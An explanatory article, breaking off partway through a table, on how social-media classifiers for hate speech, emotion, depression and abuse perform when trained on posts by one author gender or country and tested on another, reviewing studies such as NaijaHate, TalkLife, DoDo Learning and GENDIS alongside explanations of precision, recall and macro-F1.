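# Social-media text classifiers trained on one author gender or country and tested on another

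## What it means to train on one group of authors and test on another

A text classifier is a program that sorts writing into categories, such as hateful and not hateful, after learning from examples that people have sorted by hand. Social-media platforms use classifiers to pick out posts for moderators, and researchers use them to estimate how people feel from what they write. The examples a classifier learns from are often written mostly by people from one country or of one gender. A classifier that does well on posts by those people may do worse on posts by others, whether it detects hate speech, abuse, emotion, depression or sentiment.

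*NaijaHate* (Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues, 2024) tested a hate speech detector on tweets from users whose profiles gave a location in Nigeria. The detector had been trained on HateXplain, a collection of labelled American English posts from Twitter and the social network Gab. Performance was measured by average precision, which is high when the detector ranks hateful posts above the rest. A random ranking scores roughly the share of hateful posts in the sample. The detector scored 84.2% on held-out HateXplain posts. On a set of Nigerian tweets that several detectors had ranked as most suspicious, half of which were hateful, it scored 51.8%, barely better than a random ranking. On random Nigerian tweets, of which only 0.16% were hateful, it scored 0.6%. Some errors occurred because a Hausa phrase for "How are you" contains a word that is an antisemitic slur in the United States,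 and the detector gave tweets with this greeting very high hate scores.

Who a classifier's errors hurt depends on whether it misses posts it should flag or flags posts it shouldn't. When a detector misses hate, the people under attack lose protection. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *From Languages to Geographies*, mention the Fulani, an ethnic group that is an important target of online hate in Nigeria but not in the US or the UK, so a detector trained on American posts has little chance of learning the relevant terms. Flagging harmless posts can silence the people who wrote them, and Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HateDay*, warn that automatic removal would probably also delete counter-speech, the replies that argue against hate. In mental-health tools, the serious error is missing distress. The review *AI Models for Depressive Disorder Detection and Diagnosis* (2025) cautions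 that people express depression differently in different places, and that a model trained on one cultural group may not work on another.

### How a classifier is made

The way posts are collected already favours some authors. Hate is so rare that a random sample of a few thousand tweets might contain only a handful of examples, so dataset builders usually search for keywords. For one of their training samples, Tonneau and colleagues used 89 hate-related words and 45 names for communities that often face hate in Nigeria, and about a third of the 1,607 tweets in that sample were hateful. A keyword list written for one country finds that country's hate, and Chilean search terms are a main reason why Chile accounts for so much of the Spanish-language hate speech data.

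Next, people label the posts. Commonly, three annotators label each post using written guidelines, and the majority decides the final label. Sometimes authors label their own posts, as on TalkLife, a platform for sharing emotional experiences, where users tag their posts with a mood. The two kinds of label can differ because outside annotators have only the text to judge from.

The program then has to turn text into numbers. In the older approach each word or short phrase becomes a feature. Huang, Xing and colleagues (2020), in *Multilingual Twitter Corpus and Baselines for Evaluating Demographic Bias*, counted runs of one to three words, gave more weight to those that are frequent in a post but rare in the collection, and kept at most 15,000 features per language. Logistic regression, the method through which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, teach text classification,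 multiplies each feature x by a learned weight w, adds everything up with a constant b, and squeezes the sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

Training means finding the weights that make the human labels most probable. These weights can fail on new authors. A slang word that never occurs in the training posts has no weight, and a word that reliably indicated abuse among the training authors keeps its weight for the new authors, even if they mean something else by it.

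The newer approach is fine-tuning, which takes a language model that has already learned from an enormous amount of unlabelled text which words occur in which contexts, and trains it further on the labelled posts. A fine-tuned model can interpret a word that is missing from the labelled posts, because the word may have appeared in the earlier text. When researchers say a classifier "never saw" a group, they normally mean that none of the labelled posts came from that group. The underlying language model may well have been trained on some of the group's posts. Tonneau and colleagues suspect this is true of BERTweet, a model trained on English tweets that did unusually well on Nigerian ones. Another approach is zero-shot classification, in which someone describes the categories to a general language model and asks it to classify posts without any labelled examples of the task.

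Most trained classifiers give each post a score, and posts that score above a chosen threshold count as hateful. A lower threshold catches more hateful posts but also flags more harmless ones. Builders usually choose the threshold using posts like those they trained on. If the classifier scores another group's greetings as high as it should score slurs, the same threshold will flag far more of that group's harmless posts.

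The last step is to score the classifier on held-out posts, which were not used in training. Huang and colleagues split their posts at random, with 70% for training, 15% for tuning and 15% for the final test. A random split is a problem when some authors post a lot, because their posts can land in both the training and test portions. Their Polish data contain 10,919 tweets from only 86 users, so nearly every author in the test portion must also appear in the training portion, and a classifier can score higher by recognising personal writing habits. A fair within-group score, where training and test posts come from the same group, requires different authors in the two portions. A cross-group score meets this condition automatically because the test group is absent from the training data. Comparing it with a within-group score based on overlapping authors will exaggerate the drop in performance.

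### Precision, recall and macro-F1

Suppose a classifier reads 1,000 posts, 100 of them abusive (the counts are invented).

| | Abusive | Not abusive |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 30 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 870 |

Precision, the share of flagged posts that are abusive, is 60 of 90, or 0.67. Recall, the share of abusive posts that the classifier flags, is 60 of 100, or 0.60. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.63 and stays low if either is low. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 0.93 here, but a classifier that never flags anything would reach 0.90. Researchers therefore seldom rely on accuracy when the class they care about is rare.

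Macro-F1 is usually the plain average of the F1 scores for each class. The "not abusive" class has an F1 of 0.96, so macro-F1 is 0.80, while the classifier that flags nothing gets only 0.47. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, points out that another formula has the same name. It averages precision and recall over the classes before combining them, and its result can differ from the usual one by as much as 0.5.

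Opitz also shows that macro-F1 changes with how common each class is, which matters a good deal when comparing groups. Suppose a second group of 1,000 posts has only 10 abusive ones, and the classifier treats each kind of post exactly as before, catching 60% of the abuse and wrongly flagging one harmless post in thirty. It finds 6 abusive posts and wrongly flags 33 harmless ones. Precision falls from 0.67 to 0.15 and macro-F1 from 0.80 to 0.61, although the classifier recognises both kinds of post as well as it did before.

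### Two questions that are easy to confuse

Whether a classifier trained on all groups makes more errors on one of them is a different question from whether a classifier trained on one group works on another. People often use evidence about one question to answer the other.

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of test problems for machine learning, defines the difference formally by treating the training data as a mixture of groups. Each group d has its own distribution P(d) of posts and labels and makes up a share q(d) of the data. In subpopulation shift, every test group appears in the training data but in a different proportion, and the usual aim is to do well on the group where the classifier performs worst. In domain generalization, the test groups have a training share of zero. Many real datasets fall between the two, with some groups present in training but very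 rare.

In *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men*, Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues (2026) ran ready-made emotion and sentiment classifiers on TalkLife posts and compared the output with the mood tags users had given their own posts. Error rates were consistently higher on men's posts. Because the study tested existing classifiers, it doesn't show how well a classifier trained only on women's posts would work on men's.

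Koch, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *GENDIS*, collected YouTube comments from channels in India, Kenya and Nigeria, then trained classifiers on two countries and tested them on the third. This leave-one-group-out design is a proper test of performance on unseen groups. Compared with pooled training, where all three countries contribute labelled comments, macro-F1 fell from 0.83 to 0.75 for deciding whether a comment refers to gender at all, and from 0.67 to 0.47 for deciding whether the reference was negative, positive or neutral.

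Even with the right design, it is easy to compare the wrong pair of scores. Imagine two equally large training sets, one by men and one by women. The classifier trained on men scores 0.76 on men and 0.74 on women, and the one trained on women scores 0.80 on women. Somebody who looks only at the first classifier sees a drop of 0.02 and concludes that gender hardly matters. But on women's posts it is 0.06 worse than a classifier trained on women. That 0.06 is the transfer loss: on one test group, the score after training on that group minus the score after training on another group of equal size. It was hidden because women's posts are easier in this example. The difference between the two within-group scores, 0.80 − 0.76 = 0.04, is the group difficulty, and the visible drop is simply one minus the other:

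visible drop (0.02) = transfer loss (0.06) − group difficulty (0.04)

In the Nigerian case, the visible drop from 84.2% to 51.8% compares scores on two different sets of posts. Comparing two versions of the same language model on the second set is a better guide to the transfer loss. The version fine-tuned on Nigerian tweets scored 84.5%, while the American version scored 51.8%. This gap of nearly 33 points only approximates the transfer loss, because nobody matched the two training sets for size or for how the posts were chosen and labelled.

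### Whose gender, and whose country

If a man posts an insult about a woman and three annotators decide whether it is abuse, "gender bias" in the resulting classifier could refer to the gender of any of these people. *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification* (2020) separates the gender of the person speaking, the person spoken to and the person spoken about, and the annotators' gender should be considered separately too. These meanings are often confused. WILDS groups its comment data by the demographic identities that the comments mention, so a comment about Christians belongs to the Christian group whoever wrote it. In GENDIS, too, gender is what the comment is about. Huang and colleagues note that the Wikipedia comment collection used in many fairness studies records the demographics of its annotators but not of its authors. None of these datasets can show how a classifier trained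 on men's posts performs on women's.

An author's gender is hard to determine. Huang and colleagues estimated it from profile photos with face-analysis software, which matched the judgement of human raters for 94.4% of a small sample. They deliberately did not guess it from the tweets, because groups formed by how people write will differ in how they write, and any gap in classifier performance might then result from the grouping.

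Country is no simpler to define than gender. HateDay assigns authors to countries by the location in their profile, whereas GENDIS uses the country of the YouTube channel, although a popular Indian channel also has commenters from elsewhere. The annotators may come from yet another country. Tonneau and colleagues report that 48% of the crowdworkers who labelled one widely used set of English tweets were from Venezuela. They also found that none of the English hate speech datasets in their survey documented the origin of both its posts and its annotators.

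Language and country are also separate variables. English-language hate speech data come mostly from American and British authors, so a detector "for English" is largely a detector for those two countries. The Spanish verb *fregar* can have a misogynistic undertone in Spain but not in Ecuador. Studies such as *When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026), which trains a classifier on each of 14 languages and tests it on the others, therefore don't measure the effect of changing country within one language. In practice, language and country often change together. About 77% of the tweets in the Nigerian collection are in English, and the rest include Nigerian Pidgin, Hausa and Yoruba. The misread greeting was in Hausa, so it is little evidence of how the detector handles Nigerian English.

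### How two groups can differ

Under covariate shift, the groups write different kinds of text, but the same text should get the same label in both. Attacks on Fulani herders are hateful wherever they appear, but an American training set contains hardly any. Under concept shift, the same text should get a different label depending on who wrote it, as with *fregar*, or with a racial slur, where the speaker's race partly decides whether it counts as hate. In the notation of *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), where x is the text and y the label, covariate shift changes p(x) but not p(y|x), while concept shift changes p(y|x). More posts from the original group may help with covariate shift, but they cannot resolve concept shift, because the correct labels are different for the new group.

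A base-rate difference means the class is more common in one group than in the other. In the HateDay samples, annotators judged 1.7% of tweets from India hateful, 0.5% from the United States, 0.3% from Nigeria and 0.2% from Kenya. The literature sometimes calls this difference "label shift". *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) uses the term for a change in how frequent the labels are, but the 2022 taxonomy uses it for concept shift.

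## How classifiers perform on men's and women's posts

Most research on author gender runs one classifier on posts by men and by women and compares the errors. Only two studies seem to be clear examples of the stricter test, which trains one classifier on men's writing and another on women's. One study uses hotel and restaurant reviews, and the other examines depression among Reddit users. Both use older classifiers that count words.

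### Emotions on TalkLife

Smirnov and colleagues analysed 1,711,514 TalkLife posts, written between 2011 and 2019 by 146,883 users who had stated their gender. They kept 16 of the platform's 64 mood tags, such as Lonely, Furious and Excited, and grouped these into five emotions and then into positive and negative. Too few users gave a gender other than male or female for a statistical comparison.

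Before the analysis, the team publicly registered two opposing hypotheses. Classifiers might do worse on women's posts, because training data often underrepresent women. Or they might do worse on men's posts, because psychologists had found that women express emotion more openly and that men have more difficulty describing their feelings.

The registered tests covered three dictionaries, which score a text by looking up its words in a list, and six trained classifiers. The team later added nine general language models and used them zero-shot. Some of these tools name emotions and others only give a sentiment, so the researchers converted every output to positive, negative or neutral.

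They then counted two kinds of mistake. In a valence error, the classifier gets the sign wrong, such as by calling a sad post positive. In a salience error, it calls a post neutral when the post's author tagged a mood. The rate for each kind of mistake excludes posts with the other kind. If a classifier calls 30 of 90 negative posts positive, 30 neutral and 30 negative, its valence and salience error rates are each 30 out of 60, and its total error rate is 60 out of 90.

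Men's posts had a significantly higher valence error than women's in all 18 combinations of a registered method with positive or negative sentiment. The same was true in 43 of 45 combinations with a single emotion and 115 of 144 with a single mood tag. Women's posts never had a significantly higher error. The gap was wider for salience errors, although not every tool can return "neutral".

All nine language models also made more errors of both kinds on men's posts. This analysis was exploratory because the team had not registered it in advance. They ran only open models on their own computers to protect users' privacy, and the largest had 30 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether much larger commercial models have the same problem.

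The 18 out of 18 result is slightly weaker evidence than it seems. With so many posts, even a tiny gap is statistically significant. The test also treats posts as independent, although the average user wrote almost twelve of them, and all 18 combinations use the same collection of posts. The pattern is convincing mainly because it recurs across separate moods and across tools that work in very different ways.

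One possible cause is that annotators misread men, and classifiers then learn from the mistaken labels. Smirnov and colleagues examined this using enISEAR, a set of 1,001 short descriptions of events, each tied to a particular emotion and written by an author of known gender. With the emotion word removed, five annotators tried to pick the right emotion from a list of seven. They got 27.8% of their answers wrong on men's descriptions and 23.6% on women's. The majority answer was wrong for 23.4% of men's descriptions and 18.2% of women's. The majority figures are safer to rely on because five answers about the same description aren't independent, but the difference between them was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047).

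So people also have more trouble with men's descriptions. That could put errors into training labels, but it could equally mean that men's texts contain fewer clues for any reader to use. The dictionary results support the second explanation, because the dictionaries rely on ratings of words rather than on labelled posts by men and women, and they showed the same gap. *Gender bias in sentiment analysis* (Thelwall, 2018) also used dictionaries, on TripAdvisor reviews, and concluded that men's sentiment is harder to detect because it is less explicit. Adapting the dictionaries to each gender didn't noticeably help.

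### From missed posts to apparent differences in mood

Researchers often use these classifiers to compare how common an emotion is in two groups, or in one group at two times. If a classifier misses more of men's sadness than of women's, women will look sadder than men even when they aren't. Smirnov and colleagues measure this distortion with what they call the bias attribution factor.

Let f be the true share of posts that express the emotion, equal for both genders. The classifier misses a share e of these posts when women wrote them and e + Δ when men did. It therefore finds the emotion in f(1 − e) of women's posts and f(1 − e − Δ) of men's. The factor is the relative difference between the two:

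k̂ = f(1 − e) / f(1 − e − Δ) − 1 = Δ / (1 − e − Δ)

Suppose 40% of posts are sad in both groups, and a classifier misses 30% of the women's sad posts and 37% of the men's (the numbers are invented). It will label 28% of women's posts and 25.2% of men's posts as sad, so sadness will appear 11% more common in women's posts. This relative difference would be the same for any true share of sad posts that both groups had in common, but it depends on how many sad posts the classifier misses overall. If it missed 60% and 67%, the same gap of seven percentage points would make sadness appear 21% more common in women's posts.

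In the TalkLife data the factor reached 50%, and it exceeded 10% in 48% of the combinations of method and mood tag. Averaged over methods, it was highest for Excited (23.7%), Furious (16.6%) and Lonely (15.5%), and lowest for Angry (5.3%), Frustrated (4.1%) and Annoyed (3.8%). Furious and Angry are far apart although both are forms of anger, so the pattern is more complicated than classifiers recognising men's anger and missing their other feelings.

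For scale, Smirnov and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which anxiety rose by 20% with the election of a prime minister in Spain, and sadness by 40% in the United States after the death of the basketball player Kobe Bryant. But the factor describes the extreme case of comparing an all-female group with an all-male one. In the first example above, if women's share of the posts rises from 50% to 70%, the detected sadness goes from 26.6% to 27.2%, an increase of about 2%. The distortion is therefore much smaller in a study that follows a whole platform over time than in one that compares men with women, unless the platform's gender mix changes drastically. The formula also leaves out false alarms, which are posts where the classifier detects an emotion that isn't there.

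### Training on one gender and testing on the other

Thelwall (2018), in *Gender bias in machine learning for sentiment analysis*, tested how much the gender of the reviewers in the training data matters. The classifier predicted ratings on a five-step scale from the text of TripAdvisor reviews of English hotels and restaurants by UK residents. Thelwall inferred gender from first names, using only names that were at least 90% male or 90% female in the 1990 US census. He included one review per person so that no reviewer appeared in both the training and test data. He trained on men's reviews, women's reviews and an even mixture, with the same total number of reviews in each set and the same number at each rating.

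The score was the correlation between predicted and actual ratings, where 1 is a perfect match. For three-star hotels and 4,000 reviews, scores were between 0.775 and 0.78 on women's reviews and between 0.745 and 0.76 on men's, whatever the training set. Even a classifier trained only on men's reviews therefore did better on women's. Training on the other gender lowered the score by at most about 0.005 on women's reviews and 0.015 on men's.

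The gender of the training authors had some effect in Thelwall's tests, which covered 14 combinations of business type and training size. Training on women's reviews gave the worst result on men's reviews in 13 combinations, and training on men's reviews gave the worst result on women's reviews in nine. But same-gender training wasn't reliably the best choice, and it never came first with 8,000 reviews, the largest training size. More data helped more than matching the gender. Training on 1,000 men's reviews was always less accurate than training on 2,000 reviews by both genders. Thelwall therefore saw little use for separate classifiers and preferred an approach by Volkova, Wilson and Yarowsky, which ignores words whose sentiment differs between men and women.

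The other experiment concerns depression. Sherman, Harrigian and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Role of Gender*, started with Reddit users who displayed their gender beside their posts in r/AskMen and r/AskWomen. They collected everything these users posted in 2019 and counted those who had posted in r/depression as depressed. They then removed the r/depression posts, along with terms people commonly use to disclose a mental illness, so that the classifier couldn't rely on them. After balancing, the data contained 1,541 men and 1,325 women, and the researchers set aside a fifth of these users for testing.

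One classifier was trained only on men's posts and the other only on women's. One scored 0.770 on men's posts and 0.702 on women's, and the other scored 0.758 and 0.707. The paper's text doesn't name the metric or explicitly state which classifier is which. If the first pair of scores belongs to the classifier trained on men, as the order of the description suggests, training on the other gender lowered scores by 0.012 on men's posts and 0.005 on women's. If it belongs to the classifier trained on women, training on the other gender raised scores by those amounts. In either case, both classifiers scored 0.05 to 0.07 higher on men's posts than on women's, a difference several times larger than the effect of changing the training gender.

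The test sets are small, with about 308 men and 265 women. If the scores are accuracies, training on the other gender led to only about four more misclassified men and one more misclassified woman, which is well within chance. Even the gap between the genders could be partly chance. The training sets also differed somewhat in size. Still, as in Thelwall's results, performance depended much more on whose posts were being classified than on whose posts were used for training.

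### Depression, gender and race

*Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media* (Aguirre, Harrigian and Dredze, 2021), a slightly earlier study from the same university, shows how much a gender gap can depend on who else is in the data. The study covers two Twitter collections already used in depression research. CLPsych contains 475 users who had publicly mentioned a depression diagnosis and 475 matched controls. MULTITASK contains 1,400 of each and includes part of CLPsych.

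Neither collection recorded race, so Aguirre and colleagues estimated race and gender from the tweets with classifiers that were about 82% and 83% accurate, respectively. They kept only the users whose estimates had a confidence score above 95%, and compared this group with the demographics expected from surveys of depression in the United States and of American Twitter users. Women and white people were overrepresented in both collections, and the training portion of CLPsych had no Hispanic men. There were so few Black, Asian and Hispanic users that the researchers had to combine them into one category, people of colour.

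They then trained a logistic regression on all groups together and calculated F1 for each group, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Test group | CLPsych | MULTITASK |
|---|---|---|
| White women | 0.77 ± 0.005 | 0.84 ± 0.002 |
| White men | 0.74 ± 0.008 | 0.83 ± 0.005 |
| Women of colour | 0.41 ± 0.013 | 0.91 ± 0.003 |
| Men of colour | 0.76 ± 0.035 | 0.45 ± 0.016 |

Among white users, the gender gap is 0.03 in one collection and 0.01 in the other. Among people of colour, the gap is much larger and changes direction, with women of colour scoring lowest in CLPsych and highest in MULTITASK. The narrow intervals come from 100 rounds of resampling the same users, so they don't measure how much the scores would change with a different handful of women of colour. A reversal this large suggests that the results depended heavily on a few individuals.

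Group size explained only part of the problem. When Aguirre and colleagues trained on CLPsych with the same number of users from each group, errors remained higher for people of colour. Scores for the small groups also kept rising after all their members were in the training set and only users from larger groups were being added, so some of what the classifier learned from one group carried over to others. In MULTITASK, a training set with equal numbers from each group raised F1 for men of colour only from 0.45 to 0.48, while the score for white women fell from 0.84 to 0.69, presumably because much less data was left. Matching the proportions to American depression rates raised F1 for men of colour more, to 0.54 or 0.56 depending on the survey.

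### Why the gap changes direction

Classifiers did worse on men's emotions and ratings, but Sherman and colleagues found that they did worse on women's depression. *Gender Bias When Using Artificial Intelligence to Assess Anorexia Nervosa* (Solans Noguero, Ramírez-Cifuentes and colleagues, 2023) found the same for anorexia, using Spanish-language tweets by 177 people with signs of the disorder, 127 of them women, and by 326 controls. Classifiers missed 8.2% of the affected women and 0.5% of the affected men. The ratio between these rates is unreliable because there were only 50 affected men, so a single miss would already be 2%. But balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of affected and unaffected users classified correctly, was also lower for women with every type of classifier.

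Training a separate classifier for each gender made things worse. In the worst case, balanced accuracy was 0.913 for men and 0.844 for women. Women's results improved when men's data was added to the training set. This isn't a strict cross-gender test, and the combined training set was also larger, but the improvement is hard to reconcile with the idea that the classifier misjudged women because it had learned too much from men.

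A likely reason the gender gap changes direction is that the tasks have different requirements. A classifier can recognise a mood or a rating only if the author expresses it, so it does better on the more explicit group. To recognise an illness, it has to separate ill people from healthy people who may write in much the same way. Frequent use of "I" and "we" is a known marker of depression on Twitter, but Aguirre and colleagues found that women tended to use these pronouns more than men whether or not they were depressed. A classifier can therefore mistake a healthy woman for a depressed one. This would fit the Reddit result, where Sherman and colleagues thought women were being flagged as depressed too often, though neither team tested the explanation directly.

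Results also depend on which errors a study counts. Every TalkLife post in the analysis carried a positive or negative mood, so a classifier could not raise a false alarm by labeling a neutral post as emotional. A classifier that readily labels women's writing as emotional would make few salience errors on TalkLife and many false alarms on Reddit, so both findings could come from the same tendency.

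The anorexia result fits this account less well, because those classifiers missed affected women. This may be due to how researchers found the accounts. They searched for terms common in eating-disorder communities, and the few men they found this way may have been unusually explicit. The Reddit labels are open to a similar doubt. Someone posting in r/depression may be asking for advice about a friend or relative, and if women do this more often, their scores will be lower for a reason unrelated to how they write about themselves.

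### Abuse aimed at men and at women

For *DoDo Learning* (2023), Williams, Kirk and colleagues collected 28,000 English-language tweets, with 7,000 addressed to each of four groups: male British members of parliament (MPs), female British MPs, and players in England's top men's and women's football divisions. Gender here is that of the person addressed. The researchers did not record the gender of the people who wrote the tweets, and the same person may well have written to both men and women.

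The study's design is otherwise close to ideal. Each group had 3,000 tweets for training, 1,000 for tuning and 3,000 for testing, and annotators marked every tweet as positive, neutral, critical or abusive. The test tweets were a random sample, while half of the training tweets came from a search for abusive and hateful keywords. Williams and colleagues fine-tuned the language model deBERTa-v3 three times, from different random starts, and averaged the macro-F1 scores. For the main comparison they trained on two groups at a time, so each training set had 6,000 tweets.

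| Test tweets aimed at | Trained on tweets at the same group | Trained on tweets at the other group | Transfer loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.722 | 0.724 | −0.002 |
| Men | 0.718 | 0.690 | 0.028 |
| MPs | 0.682 | 0.576 | 0.106 |
| Footballers | 0.654 | 0.560 | 0.094 |

A classifier trained on tweets at men scored slightly higher on tweets at women (0.724) than on tweets at men (0.718). When trained on tweets at women, its score dropped from 0.722 on tweets at women to 0.690 on tweets at men. Scores were almost identical when the classifier was trained and tested on the same group, so neither group of tweets was much harder to classify.

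The small loss in one direction may have more to do with the supply of abusive tweets than with gender. Williams and colleagues also trained classifiers on single groups and reported the best of three runs. For MPs, training on tweets at the same gender gave higher scores, by 0.029 for men and 0.018 for women. For footballers, training on tweets at men gave higher scores for both genders. On tweets at women, it scored 0.719, compared with 0.676 for training on tweets at women. The two footballer training sets were the same size, but the men's set contained 867 abusive and 475 critical tweets, while the women's contained 481 and 282. Having more examples of these rarer classes helps considerably under macro-F1. The scores for female footballers are also especially noisy because their test set had just 43 abusive tweets.

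The loss between professions is far larger, at about 0.1 in both directions. Part of it may come from the mix of tweets and how they were labelled, rather than from language. MPs received mostly critical or abusive tweets and footballers mostly positive ones. Crowdworkers, most of them from Venezuela, labelled the football tweets, while 23 trained annotators, most of them British, labelled the tweets at MPs and agreed with one another more often. The comparison between men and women is cleaner because it stays within one profession, where the tweets were labelled the same way.

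Williams and colleagues then tested which tweets to label when money is limited. With 3,000 training tweets, an even split between male footballers and male MPs gave a macro-F1 of 0.708 on the combined test set. A split between male and female footballers gave 0.673, and one between male and female MPs gave 0.661. Training on 6,000 tweets about a single profession still scored lower than the 3,000 split between the two professions, with 0.667 for footballers and 0.675 for MPs. When the training tweets covered all four groups, quadrupling their number from 3,000 to 12,000 raised the score only from 0.701 to 0.731.

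Leaving one group out of training rarely lowered the score much. At the full training budget, leaving out the female MPs lowered it by 0.029, while leaving out any other group lowered it by 0.007 or less. When the total stayed at 3,000 tweets, leaving a group out raised or lowered the score by at most 0.007. The more words two groups' tweets had in common, the better a classifier trained on one tended to do on the other (correlation 0.7), so comparing vocabulary gave some indication of where a classifier would do poorly.

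A classifier that works for one group may need only a few new labelled examples to work for another. Williams and colleagues took each single-group classifier and continued its training on tweets from another group, in steps from 50 to 3,000. In almost every case, 125 new tweets clearly improved performance on the new group. Going beyond 500 added little, except when a classifier for male footballers was adapted to male MPs. Performance on the original group generally held up and sometimes improved, for instance when a classifier for female MPs was trained further on tweets at male MPs.

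## How classifiers perform across countries

Changing the country of the training authors often makes a large difference to a classifier's score, whereas changing their gender made little difference in Thelwall's experiments. For example, a classifier of how YouTube comments treat gender reached a macro-F1 of 0.70 when trained on comments from the test country, but 0.47 when trained on comments from two other countries. Thelwall compared British men and women who were reviewing the same kinds of business in the same language, but people in different countries often write in different languages and on different platforms, and researchers usually hire different annotators to label their posts. Any of these differences can lower a cross-country score.

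### Comments about gender in India, Kenya and Nigeria

The two scores above come from GENDIS, which contains 3,200 comments from each of its three countries. Koch and colleagues collected the comments from the 5,000 most-subscribed YouTube channels in each country. They drew 1,500 at random, found another 1,500 by searching for local gender-related keywords, and added 200 that contained none of the keywords.

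Three annotators from the country in question labelled each comment, seeing only its text. They first decided whether the comment refers to gender. A "she" or "he" is enough, as is a gendered insult or a remark about someone's looks. If the comment refers to gender, they labelled its stance as negative, positive, neutral or unsure. Stance means how the comment treats gender, whatever its tone, so "He's the man of the house" is negative under the guidelines because it enforces a gender role.

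Koch and colleagues trained two classifiers. For the first, they fine-tuned XLM-R, a multilingual language model, in the usual way. For the second, they used SetFit, a method designed for small datasets. It adjusts a language model so that comments with the same label get similar numerical representations, then fits a simple classifier to those representations. They also tested four general language models zero-shot, giving them the label definitions but no labelled examples.

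| Method | Gender reference | Stance |
|---|---|---|
| SetFit, trained on the test country | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| SetFit, trained on all three countries | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| SetFit, trained on the two other countries | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| gpt-5.4, zero-shot | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| gpt-5-nano, zero-shot | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Gemma-2-9B, zero-shot | 0.79 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, zero-shot | 0.76 | 0.41 |

When SetFit was trained without labelled comments from the test country, its macro-F1 over all three countries fell by 0.09 for detecting gender references and by 0.23 for judging stance. XLM-R's stance score fell less, from 0.58 to 0.49, but mainly because it was lower to begin with. After training on other countries, the two classifiers scored almost the same.

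Koch and colleagues attribute the drop to differences between the countries, not to the amount of training data. For the same-country scores, they split each country's comments into five parts and tested on each part in turn after training on the other four, so each classifier was trained on about 2,560 comments. Classifiers trained on the two other countries did much worse, even though they were trained on 6,400 comments.

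This argument rules out training size as the explanation, but it doesn't show that culture is responsible, because several other things, most obviously language, also differ between countries. Hindi appears in 46% of the Indian comments and Tamil in 11%, while Swahili appears in 51% of the Kenyan ones. A classifier trained on Kenyan and Nigerian comments therefore gets hardly any labelled examples of the main Indian languages. Even when trained on all three countries, SetFit scored 0.90 at detecting gender references in English comments and only 0.73 in comments written entirely in a local language. For stance, the scores were 0.71 and 0.62. English comments were also easier to classify within each country, so this gap isn't just a difference between countries. Separating language from country would require repeating the held-out test on English comments alone, which Koch and colleagues did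 not do.

Each country also had its own three annotators, who may have applied the stance labels differently. The mix of stances also varies. In the Indian and Kenyan samples, neutral comments outnumber positive ones by almost six to one, but the Nigerian sample has 337 positive comments and only 237 neutral ones. A classifier that has learned to favour "neutral" from the Indian and Kenyan samples will mislabel many Nigerian comments, even if it handles their language equally well.

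The keyword search could also have widened the gap. The team took up to 20 comments for each local keyword, so a classifier trained on the test country had often seen the same keyword in training. This advantage was probably small, at least for gender references. On the randomly drawn comments alone, SetFit trained on all three countries scored 0.84 for gender references and 0.64 for stance, close to its results on the full set.

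### Differences between the three countries

The table below compares annotator agreement with model performance. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The SetFit scores are for models trained on data from all three countries.

| Country | Agreement: reference | Agreement: stance | SetFit: reference | SetFit: stance | gpt-5-nano: reference | gpt-5-nano: stance |
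|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| Kenya | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| Nigeria | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.57 |

Annotators agreed least on the Nigerian comments, yet SetFit scores highest on them. For stance, one likely reason is that the benchmark leaves out comments on which no two annotators chose the same stance. This excluded 306 comments in Nigeria (18.9% of those about gender), 42 in Kenya and 14 in India. Many were short phrases such as "big boy" or the Igbo *nwanyi oma* ("good woman"), which some annotators read as description and others as praise or stereotype. Removing them makes the Nigerian stance test easier, but it doesn't explain the high score for gender references, because that test includes every comment.

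India had the lowest held-out score for gender references, at 0.69, partly because its comments are harder to classify. Even when trained on all three countries, SetFit scored only 0.79 on Indian comments. Leaving India out of training therefore lowered the score by 0.10, not much more than the overall drop of 0.08. India also has the smallest share of comments containing English, at 58%, compared with 67% in Kenya and 82% in Nigeria. This is consistent with an explanation based on language, but three countries are too few to establish a pattern.

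For a country without labelled comments, the zero-shot models gpt-5.4 and gpt-5-nano both beat a SetFit classifier trained on the other two countries at both tasks. Local labels still had some value on the randomly drawn comments, where gpt-5.4's stance score fell to 0.53, compared with 0.64 for SetFit trained on all three countries. The team used only one prompt for the language models, so a better prompt might have narrowed this gap.

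Some comments are probably from abroad, since 6% to 12% of the comments in each sample contain a language not on the country's list, such as Russian or Arabic.

### Degrees of extreme speech in four countries

*Listening to Affected Communities to Define Extreme Speech* (Maronikolakis, Wisiorek and colleagues, 2022) tested how classifiers transfer between individual countries. Its dataset, XtremeSpeech, contains 20,297 passages from Brazil, Germany, India and Kenya, about 5,000 from each. Local fact-checkers found and labelled the passages. The classifier must decide whether each passage is derogatory, exclusionary (it calls for or implies the exclusion of a vulnerable group) or dangerous (it has a reasonable chance of triggering harm). None of the passages is harmless, so the dataset tests whether a classifier can judge how severe hostile speech is, not whether it can find hostile speech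 among ordinary posts.

The team fine-tuned mBERT, a language model pre-trained on text in many languages, on data from one country at a time and tested it on all four. They call their scores F1, but the scores appear to be recall. A classifier that labels every passage derogatory gets 100 for that label, which F1 wouldn't allow because it penalizes wrong guesses. The table averages recall over the three labels, using the posts set aside for tuning. For Germany it leaves out the dangerous label, because the German data contain only 16 such passages.

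| Trained on | Brazil | Germany | India | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 49 | 50 | 33 | 33 |
| Germany | 31 | 64 | 37 | 37 |
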